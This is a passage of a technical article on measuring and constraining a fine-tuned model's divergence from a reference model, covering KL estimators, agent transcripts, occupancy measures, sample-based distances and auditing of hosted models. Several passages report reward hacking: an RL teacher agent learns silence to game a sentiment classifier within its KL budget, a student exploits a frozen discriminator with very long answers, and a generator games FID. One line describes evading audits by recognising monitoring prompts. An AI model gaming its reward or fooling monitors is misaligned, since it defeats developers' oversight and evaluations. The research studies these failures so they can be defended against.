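Using K3 in the reward can push the model away from the reference. Once the probability of A, the answer the reference prefers, has fallen to 0.01, K3 subtracts 84.5β from the reward each time the model gives A, whereas K1 would add 4.5β.

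K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is unbiased when K2 is used in the loss, because the gradient of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times ∇log π. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but trains on K2's gradient. It also warns that K2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the model.

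Even a correct gradient for each token omits that token's effect on the tokens that follow. Both models may assign high probability to an opening phrase but very different probabilities to the text it leads to. Tang and Munos account for this by weighting each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the text. They found these mistakes in widely used open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO, an algorithm used to train many reasoning models.

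### What the placement does in training

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues compared the placements of K1 and K3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. They varied β from 0.05 to 1 and always updated on fresh samples.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
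| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward divergence, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at β = 0.05, where it performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected given the zero gradient. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the unstable runs.

K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable placement. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. Adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient, also beat K3 in the loss.

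These comparisons hold β constant, but the same β does not keep the two models equally close to the reference. Shah and colleagues found a lower forward divergence with K3 in the loss, so part of the accuracy gap may come from a tighter constraint. They measured accuracy but not whether safety training survived.

Large training runs often update on samples from slightly older versions of the model, because waiting for fresh ones leaves processors idle. None of the four placements has a correct gradient when the samples are older. Shah and colleagues still found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, with β at only 0.005.

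For diffusion language models, Ou and colleagues recommend K2 instead. They replaced each model's log-probability for a whole answer with its ELBO and compared the three estimators in the loss when training on Sudoku puzzles. With K1, the reward rose, fluctuated and then fell to zero, while the estimated divergence became negative. With K3, the reward stayed low. Training with K2 was steady and reached the highest reward.

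K3 failed because it exponentiates the ELBO difference for the whole answer. If the reference's ELBO is 20 nats higher than the trained model's, K3 is about 485 million and K2 is 200. K2 also squares the difference, so a negative difference cannot become a bonus. The comparison covers one task and does not include K1 in the reward. A developer who trains with K2 should log another estimator to monitor drift, since K2's value is not the divergence.

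### The probability of an agent's transcript

An agent alternates between writing text and receiving *observations* such as search results, error messages or file contents. Let aₜ be what the agent writes on turn t, hₜ everything it has seen before that turn, and oₜ the observation that follows. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a transcript as a product of agent terms and environment terms:

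P(transcript) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ P_env(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

For the reference, π₀ replaces π but P_env stays the same, because a search engine returns the same results whichever model sent the query. The environment terms therefore cancel from the ratio:

log( P(transcript) / P₀(transcript) ) = Σ log( π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ).

The developer does not need the probability of a web page or an error message. This justifies *masking*, the standard practice of leaving tool output in the model's context but excluding its tokens from the loss. Without the mask, the sum would include the models' predictions of text that neither model wrote. If a command returns a 5,000-token log and the fine-tuned model assigns each token a log-probability 0.01 higher than the reference does, the sum rises by 50 nats even though the agent's actions are the same.

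Masking still accounts for the consequences of the agent's actions, because the average runs over transcripts of the fine-tuned agent in its environment. By the data-processing inequality, the total also bounds the divergence between the fine-tuned and reference agents in anything that follows from their transcripts, such as the final contents of a database.

### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation requires that the log contain everything the trained model wrote and that everything else behave identically for both models.

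**Sub-agents.** An orchestrating agent can start other agents and receive only their final reports. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites Moonshot's claim that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. If the sub-agents use the weights being trained, their text belongs in the agent terms. If the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens and 100 such sub-agents write 10,000 each, masking the sub-agents' text as tool output leaves 99.8% of the model's text unmeasured. Zhang proposes logging the whole *orchestration trace*, which includes when sub-agents are started, their messages and tool calls, and the decision to stop. Frozen sub-agents can count as part of the environment if the reference would use the same ones.

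When its context fills up, Composer 2 summarises its own work and continues from the summary. Training applies the final reward to the summary tokens too. Because the agent chooses what information to carry forward, the developer has to count each summary as an action when measuring drift. To score later turns, the developer has to give the reference model the same summary the agent received, not the full history. If a separate frozen model wrote the summaries, they would be part of the environment instead of the agent's actions.

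Developers often generate text with one program, the sampler, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. Composer 2 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and small numerical differences between the programs can send a token to different sub-networks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes *router replay*, in which the sampler records which sub-networks it used for each token and the trainer uses the same ones. A drift estimate that takes one model's log-probabilities from the sampler and the other's from the trainer includes the mismatch between the programs. This error need not average out, because it is a KL divergence between the two programs' distributions. An error of 0.001 nats per token adds 20 nats over 20,000 tokens. Scoring both models with the same program removes this error from the log-ratio.

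If the reference was not trained on a tool's call syntax, it may give each formatting token a low probability. Twelve tokens at 10% each add nearly 28 nats to the total the first time the agent calls the tool. The cancellation still holds, but most of the total comes from formatting. A developer can first teach the format by supervised training and use the resulting model as the reference, though this new reference needs its own safety tests.

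Tools may also differ between training and deployment. Cursor applies stricter checks to tool arguments in some training environments and removes certain tools. The cancellation still holds because both models run in the same environment, but the average is measured in training and may differ in the product.

### Why a total can mislead

If the reference deletes a customer's backups once in a million episodes and the fine-tuned agent does so every time, the change adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the divergence. A harmless change in style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 200 nats over 20,000 tokens. If the penalty is on the total divergence, the style change needs more than 14 times as much additional reward to offset its penalty.

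Averaging over tokens would make the deletion even harder to notice on a training chart, because 13.8 nats over 20,000 tokens is 0.0007 nats per token.

Recording the log-ratio of each tool call separately helps, especially if the developer reviews the largest values as well as the average. A call with a log-ratio of 7 nats is about 1,100 times as likely under the fine-tuned agent as under the reference. But an agent can also reach a rare outcome through steps that each look ordinary. If the reference would take each of ten steps with probability 1/4, it completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. If the fine-tuned agent always completes the sequence, its log-ratio is only 1.4 nats at each step.

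### Comparing the situations that agents reach

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. Imagine stopping an episode at a random moment and recording the state and the action. The distribution of these records is the *occupancy measure*:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E Σ γᵗ · 1[sₜ = s and aₜ = a].

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later time steps less weight, and the bracket is 1 when the policy takes action a in state s at time t and 0 otherwise.

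One example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so the two policies' actions look similar, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

This is consistent with the bound for whole transcripts. Stopping at a random moment is a way of processing an episode, and processing cannot increase KL divergence, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures cannot exceed the total divergence between episodes. But the action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues test averages over time steps, and the average can be small even when the total is large. Occupancy measures also let the developer choose which differences to count. If two agents word their commands differently but reach the same states equally often, the divergence between their state distributions is zero.

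Their theorem uses the χ² divergence, the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the fine-tuned policy's states and actions. It penalises rare behaviour much more than KL does, because it grows with the ratio itself and not its logarithm. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference, and measure each reward's improvement in standard deviations under the reference. If the reference sometimes visits everything that the new policy visits, then

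true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy improvement − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

In the three-answer example, χ² is 15.4 and the proxy rises by 3.6 standard deviations, so the theorem guarantees a better true reward if ρ is above 0.39. However, ρ is hard to estimate because the reference produces C only 1% of the time. A sample of 100 human-rated outputs has a 37% chance of containing no C, and the estimate would then omit the answer that training later amplifies.

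In most environments nobody can calculate the occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. They alternate between two steps:

1. Train a classifier d to tell the current policy's states and actions from the reference's. For a perfect classifier, d = log(μ/μ₀).
2. Train the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to exp(d).

They tested this in four simulated environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). The occupancy columns cover both states and actions.

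| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Nearly all the benefit in glucose control came from using occupancy, while most of it in the gridworld came from χ². These results use each method's best penalty weight, which a developer could not identify without seeing the true reward. However, the occupancy penalties also performed well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties.

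None of these experiments involved training an agent built on a language model. For such an agent, whether occupancy adds information depends on how the developer defines the state. If the state is the whole transcript so far, the occupancy ratio is the product of the action ratios, which the developer can already calculate. To learn something new, the developer has to define the state by consequences, such as which files have changed or which permissions the agent holds. The classifier would then miss any harm that this definition leaves out.

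### When the reference only imitates a trusted person

A reference model may imitate people whom the developer trusts more than the model itself. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that keeping a fine-tuned model close to such a reference does not ensure that it stays close to how those people would behave.

Imitation training keeps KL(people‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(fine-tuned‖reference) small. Even together, they do not limit KL(fine-tuned‖people), because KL divergences do not obey a triangle inequality. For example, if people never take an action that the reference takes once in a million times, KL(fine-tuned‖people) is infinite even when the fine-tuned agent is identical to the reference.

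The gap is largest in novel situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts reward-maximising behaviour. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the counterpart has less weight only because its program is longer.

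If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that adopts the switching behaviour incurs a one-time divergence of about 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, both as a student in a conversation and as the reference for an agent playing the teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The agent's architecture enforced a fixed total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

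With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget establishing this pattern in the first few turns, after which the reference model gave silence a higher probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

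Ten nats corresponds to a rate of one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence even that often in real conversations. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the divergence per token was lower. A low average divergence per token is therefore no evidence that an agent behaves normally.

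One reply to this argument is that the theorem concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not validate the theorem directly. Another is that silence happened to be a simple strategy that scored well, so the experiment does not show that reward-maximising strategies are simple in general.

The theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists within the budget, and training may not find it. A run of 100,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of containing a behaviour with a probability of one in a million. This rarity gives some protection, but less if partial versions of the behaviour also raise the reward, because training can then make the full version more likely step by step.

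Developers can also choose a reference that has had safety training. This training can make known bad actions less probable under the reference, which increases the penalty for taking them, but it cannot cover situations that nobody thought to include.

Replacing KL with another common distance may make things worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the reference perfectly imitates a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference would never take.

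Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that remains plausible. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. As long as the true model of the person remains among the plausible ones, a limit on KL from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator at scale. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

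### Training without a reference penalty

Many developers of reasoning models and agents now set β to zero. Zou and colleagues did so for their search agents in October 2026, saying they were following recent advances. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), which trains models to summarise their reasoning and discard the details, also omits the penalty. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, a popular training library, appears to have removed its KL term. These cases show that the practice is well established, but they don't show what share of training runs follow it.

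Developers give two main reasons for omitting the penalty. The first is that it limits exploration by discouraging solutions the reference would rarely produce. In Shah and colleagues' code-reasoning experiment, the run without a penalty performed best. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of long mathematics runs but gave much lower accuracy than its own method, which varies the prompt template. The second reason is memory, since a frozen copy of a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

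Dropping the penalty can also hurt performance. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained an agent based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A second run set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising for longer. The small early penalty helped here, but it does not limit how far the model moves after step 80.

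Other researchers adjust the penalty instead of removing it. *FG-ExPO* (2026) criticises using the penalty either at full strength or not at all, and loosens it when the model fails most problems in a batch. This change and a new way of selecting problems together raised mathematics scores. Loosening the penalty at that point could be risky if the reward is exploitable, because a model gains the most from exploiting the reward on problems it cannot solve. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's own weights. This can steady training, but it does not limit the distance from the original model, and neither does GARDO's penalty with its resets.

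All these studies judge the penalty mainly by task performance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an objective with β = 0 does not depend on the base model, so training on it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

GRPO and similar algorithms usually also clip each update, which limits how much the training objective can improve by moving the model away from the version that generated the samples. Clipping makes training steadier, but many small updates can still move the model far from the reference.

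A developer can still measure drift when β is set to zero. If the developer keeps the starting weights and complete transcripts, the reference can score a few hundred of the finished agent's episodes in one pass each. The reference does not need to stay in memory during training.

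## Comparing outputs when only samples are available

A developer who cannot read probabilities from either model can still collect outputs from both and measure how the two collections differ. Developers mostly use maximum mean discrepancy, the Fréchet distance or a trained discriminator for this. All three work on one-step generators and black-box models, but each fails to detect some kinds of change.

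### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* k is a formula that scores how similar two outputs are. Let y and y′ be independent outputs of the fine-tuned model, and x and x′ independent outputs of the reference. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within each model's outputs, minus twice the average similarity between the two models' outputs. It is zero if the models are identical.

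Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers A, C, C, and the reference answers A, A, B. Within each model's answers, one of the three pairs matches. Of the nine pairs that combine one answer from each model, two match. The estimate is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2 × 2/9, or 0.22. The exact value for the three-answer example is the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.40² + 0.01² + 0.39² = 0.31.

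Because this kernel squares the differences, it gives rare behaviour little weight. MMD² is 0.0002 both when a harmful behaviour rises from one output in a million to one in a hundred and when a harmless phrase rises from 50% of outputs to 51%. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats in the first case and 0.0002 nats in the second.

The MMD with an exact-match kernel is zero only when the two distributions are the same, but it needs far too many samples for long texts, which almost never match exactly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses a *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. This works with far fewer samples but ignores how tokens combine. Suppose the reference writes "safe, proceed" half the time and "unsafe, stop" the other half, while the fine-tuned model writes "safe, stop" and "unsafe, proceed" equally often. Each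 word has the same frequency in its position under both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though the KL divergence is infinite.

### Fréchet distance

For images, developers usually compare *features*, the numbers that a pretrained vision network computes from each image. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the fine-tuned model's features, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are those of the reference, the Fréchet distance is

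FD = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ₀ − 2(ΣΣ₀)^½ ).

For a single feature with standard deviations σ and σ₀, this is (μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)². With features from the Inception network, it is the FID, which normally compares generated images with real ones.

The Fréchet distance does not detect changes that preserve the means and covariances of the features. Suppose a feature follows a standard Gaussian under the reference but is −1 or +1 with equal probability under the fine-tuned model. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is zero, even though the feature has lost almost all of its variety. The distance also does not detect changes in anything that the vision network does not represent.

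The Fréchet distance takes many samples to estimate. Inception produces 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 images, and that the usual number is about 50,000. With too few images, even two sets from the same model will appear to differ.

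### Trained discriminators

A *discriminator* is a network that learns to tell the two models' outputs apart. Let d(y) be its score for an output and σ the logistic function, which turns the score into a probability that the output came from the fine-tuned model. Training on equal numbers of outputs minimises

−E_π[ log σ(d(y)) ] − E_π₀[ log(1 − σ(d(x))) ].

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = π/(π + π₀), or equivalently when d = log(π/π₀). A perfect discriminator's score would therefore equal the missing log-ratio, and the average of that score over fine-tuned outputs would be the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty relies on the same fact.

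A real discriminator detects only the differences it has learned to recognise, so an accuracy of 50% may mean that the models are alike or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart. It can also learn too little when the task is easy. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a single recognisable difference is enough to maximise this kind of objective. If only the fine-tuned model puts two spaces after every full stop, the discriminator can separate the texts perfectly without learning anything about their content.

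Their remedy is to limit how quickly the score can change between similar outputs. The largest difference in average score is then the transport distance, so trivial differences count for little, but so do rare changes. If one output in a thousand moves by a distance of 5, the transport distance rises by at most 0.005.

### The ln N limit

Samples limit how large a KL divergence anyone can prove, whichever method they use. Discriminators show why. For any bounded function f, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

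KL(π‖π₀) ≥ E_π[f] − ln E_π₀[e^f].

Suppose f equals F on every sampled output of the fine-tuned model and 0 on all N sampled outputs of the reference. The samples then give an estimate of F for the right-hand side, whether F is 10 or 1,000. But the reference might have a 1/N chance of producing an output with f = F, and N samples could easily miss such outputs. The true average of e^f would then be at least e^F/N, so the true right-hand side would be at most ln N.

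McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no other method can avoid the problem. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes N ≥ 2 independent samples from π₀ and returns a number B. The procedure must be *distribution-free*, meaning that for every π and π₀ the true divergence is at least B with probability 1 − δ. Then, for any π₀, B is below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the procedure is given π exactly.

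The proof constructs an alternative reference that nobody can reliably distinguish from the real one using N samples:

π̃₀ = (1 − 1/N)·π₀ + (1/N)·π.

The probability of any output under π̃₀ is at least 1/N of its probability under π, so KL(π‖π̃₀) is at most ln N. Given N samples from π̃₀, a valid procedure can therefore return more than ln N with probability at most δ. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, all N samples come from the π₀ part of the mixture and have the same distribution as samples from the real reference. Given that this happens, the procedure returns more than ln N with probability at most δ/(1/4) = 4δ. The same bound therefore holds when the samples come from π₀ itself.

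With 10,000 samples, a developer can certify a lower bound on the divergence of at most about 9.2 nats. Certifying a bound of 20 nats would take about 485 million samples. Ozair and colleagues restate the limit for a developer who has N samples from each model and knows neither distribution.

The theorem does not apply if the developer can read the reference's probabilities, so the developer can estimate an ordinary language model's divergence from a few hundred texts. It also does not rule out estimates without a guarantee, or guarantees that assume a particular form for the distributions. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator of mutual information that has no guarantee, and report that it gives meaningful results when the mutual information is large.

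Samples cannot prove that a divergence is *small*, and this limitation matters more for safety. Suppose a fine-tuned model copies the reference except that, on average, once in N outputs it does something the reference never does. Its KL divergence is infinite, but for large N a sample of N outputs misses the behaviour 37% of the time. If the behaviour occurs once in 100N outputs, the sample misses it 99% of the time. A procedure that gives harmless models a finite upper limit will therefore give one to this model too.

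Samples can put an upper bound on how often a *specified* behaviour occurs. If none of 10,000 independent outputs shows the behaviour, its frequency is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

Auditors often need to know only whether two models differ, which takes far fewer samples than measuring by how much. In Model Equality Testing, the auditor collects texts from a hosted model and from a trusted copy and computes the MMD between the two groups. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the texts between the groups and recomputes the MMD. If the original MMD is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

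Gao and colleagues tried this on language models they had compressed to lower numerical precision or watermarked. With 25 prompts, 10 samples per prompt and 50 tokens per sample, the Hamming test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one training pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

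They then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Log-probabilities make much smaller changes detectable. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the prompt "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this, average each token's log-probability, and compare the averages with earlier ones. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, using 10 one-token replies per model in each comparison. The comparison gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The MMD test did so 67.0% of the time, using 250 longer replies per model. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

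Fine-tuning with low-rank matrices was harder for every method to detect. After one step, it had moved one model's weights about 1/3,000 as far as ordinary fine-tuning had. Both used the same learning rate, though, and developers often choose a higher one for low-rank training.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it with the old model.

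*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness from the comparison. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random numbers to the model's scores and taking the highest total, so an auditor who has the weights and the random seed can repeat the choice. When the provider has run the specified model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the remaining differences come from rounding. For each mismatch, the auditor measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the auditor's own choice.

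This method detects compression to 4-bit precision almost perfectly within 300 tokens. If the provider also sends compressed copies of the network's internal activations, two tokens are enough. Small changes can be harder to detect when the provider and auditor use different processors. For one model, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from hardware differences.

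An auditor can use DiFR to confirm that a deployed model is the one they tested, but not to determine whether deliberate fine-tuning was safe, because any fine-tuning changes the scores. The other two tests have the same limitation. With about 39,000 outputs per model, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point increase in how often a phrase appears, but that increase may not matter.

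To measure the size of a change, Gao and colleagues collected ten times as many samples as they had used to detect one. One provider's Llama-3 8B had an MMD² of 0.03 from the original, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo. This suggests a substantial change, but MMD explained only 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed between versions, so an auditor would still need to find out what had changed.

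### Turning a distance into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output, but a distance between distributions describes the whole collection of outputs. Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), published by Passaro and colleagues in October 2026, uses the distance to give each output an extra reward. This reward is the negative of the rate at which the distance would change if the model produced that output slightly more often. DFR does not backpropagate through the distance calculation.

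For MMD, let ρ measure how different two outputs are. Up to a constant, the extra reward is

E_π[ ρ(y, y′) ] − E_π₀[ ρ(y, x) ].

An output gets a higher reward the more it differs from the model's other outputs, and a lower one the more it differs from the reference model's outputs. In the three-answer example, if ρ is 0 for identical answers and 1 otherwise, the reward is π₀(y) − π(y), which is 0.40 for A, −0.01 for B and −0.39 for C. The KL penalty with β = 1 would add 0.59, −0.11 and −3.69 respectively.

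MMD is much less sensitive than KL to how rare an output is under the reference. If the reference produced C once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, the MMD reward for C would change only from −0.39 to −0.40, while the KL term would fall to −12.9. For images, DFR uses a power of the distance between compressed images as ρ, so the penalty depends on how different an image is by that measure. It still does not grow without limit as the image becomes rarer under the reference.

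Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a method that already includes a velocity penalty, and added DFR to it. They compared each model at its first checkpoint to reach a given task score, so that a model could not look closer to the reference just because it had learned less. They used three random seeds and 64 images per prompt. The table shows two versions of DFR, one based on MMD and one that rewards diversity as measured by DreamSim, a network trained on human judgements of visual similarity.

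| Task, at a score of 0.96 | Method | Inception distance from original | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original model | | 0.302 |
| | RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| | RAM with MMD reward | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| | RAM with DreamSim reward | 114.5 | 0.225 |
| Text accuracy | Original model | | 0.258 |
| | RAM, best penalty weight | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| | RAM with MMD reward | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| | RAM with DreamSim reward | 136.1 | 0.224 |

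In Passaro and colleagues' experiments, diversity was up to 29% higher and drift up to 12% lower than with the velocity penalty alone, and each training step took 3% to 9% longer. The 29% comes from the DreamSim version on GenEval. They measured it with a part of DreamSim that they had not used in training, but DreamSim's parts learned from the same kind of human judgements, so the check is not fully independent. This model still lost a quarter of the original model's diversity.

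The drift figures are harder to interpret because 64 images are too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features. Even two sets of images from the original model would be some distance apart, and the main results tables do not give that distance. If it is large, the real reduction in drift may be greater than 12%.

The MMD version compares each image with eight reference images per prompt, which is enough to discourage a collapse onto one style but can do little about rare behaviour. Every run kept the velocity penalty, so the experiments do not show how well MMD would work alone.

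### Distillation without the teacher's probabilities

A discriminator can also supply the reward when the reference is a closed model. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. They collected its answers to 200,000 prompts. The student writes its own answers to the same prompts, and a discriminator D learns to score the teacher's answer higher by minimising

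−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) ).

The student's reward is D's score for its answer. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the discriminator.

The usual alternative is to fine-tune the student directly on the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues compared the two approaches using scores from GPT-4o. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on conversations like those in the training set:

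| Model | GPT-4o score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student trained with a discriminator | 52.1 | 439 |

Using the discriminator gave the better score for all five students that Chi and colleagues trained, and human judges preferred its results in most comparisons. But the better score doesn't establish closer imitation, because the discriminator-trained student wrote answers a third longer than the teacher's and shared fewer short phrases with them than the directly fine-tuned student did. Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, which may have inflated the results. In a small simulation, the method concentrated on some of the teacher's outputs and left out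 others. A developer who wants to preserve everything the reference does would need to check for this loss.

The two networks have to be evenly matched. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's initial training, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below direct fine-tuning. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a fixed set of teacher trajectories, does not train its discriminator separately first. Its student starts from different demonstrations, so we would expect the discriminator to distinguish student and teacher trajectories easily at first.

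Chi and colleagues also tried training the discriminator in advance and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

### Training against the distance used for checking

The frozen discriminator failed in the same way as a frozen reward model, and a fixed distance can too. Yang and colleagues trained image generators to minimise the Fréchet distance to real images directly. They kept running averages of the feature statistics from earlier batches, so they could estimate the distance reliably at each update without generating 50,000 new images. To check the results, they divided each model's distance from the training images by the distance between real validation images and the training images, then averaged this ratio over six vision networks.

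*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the method with a vision network that keeps learning to separate real from generated images. The table shows both groups' results for the JiT-B generator. The last column gives the average ratio over the three networks not used in the multi-network training.

| Images | FID | Ratio, six networks | Ratio, three held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
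| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original generator, 50 steps | 3.71 | 15.65 | 15.06 |
| Trained on Inception features, one step | 0.76 | 22.48 | |
| Trained on three networks, one step | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Trained on three networks and a learning one, one step | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

After training on Inception features alone, the generator's FID was less than half that of real photographs, but its average score over the six networks was worse than before training. Some of this decline may come from switching from 50 steps to one. A generator that worked in one step from the start improved on both measures, though much more on FID.

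AdvFD provides cleaner evidence. The Inception distance of a one-step JiT-B fell by 29.4% between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, while the distance measured with CLIP, a network not used in training, rose by 8.5%. In another test, Gao, Zhou and colleagues froze a generator and searched for one noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern was clearly visible and made the images worse, yet it lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

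The learning network reduced the problem but did not solve it, since the held-out distance was still six times that of real images. The network also needed careful scaling, because otherwise it could increase the distance just by making its features larger. Without that scaling, the held-out ratio rose to 40.54.

A developer who trains against one of these distances should therefore check the model with another. The check could use a vision network that was not used in training, or a new discriminator trained on some of the finished model's outputs and tested on the rest. If the developer uses this second measure to pick the best of dozens of checkpoints, it becomes part of the optimisation too, and the final check needs a different measure.

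## Limiting drift by selecting among the reference model's own samples

A developer who can sample from the reference but cannot get its output probabilities can leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. The simplest way is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the reference produces n outputs for a prompt, the proxy reward scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring output. No step uses those probabilities, so the method works for one-step image generators and for models behind an API. It also limits how much more likely any output can become than it was under the reference, however wrong the proxy reward is.

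### The limit on each output

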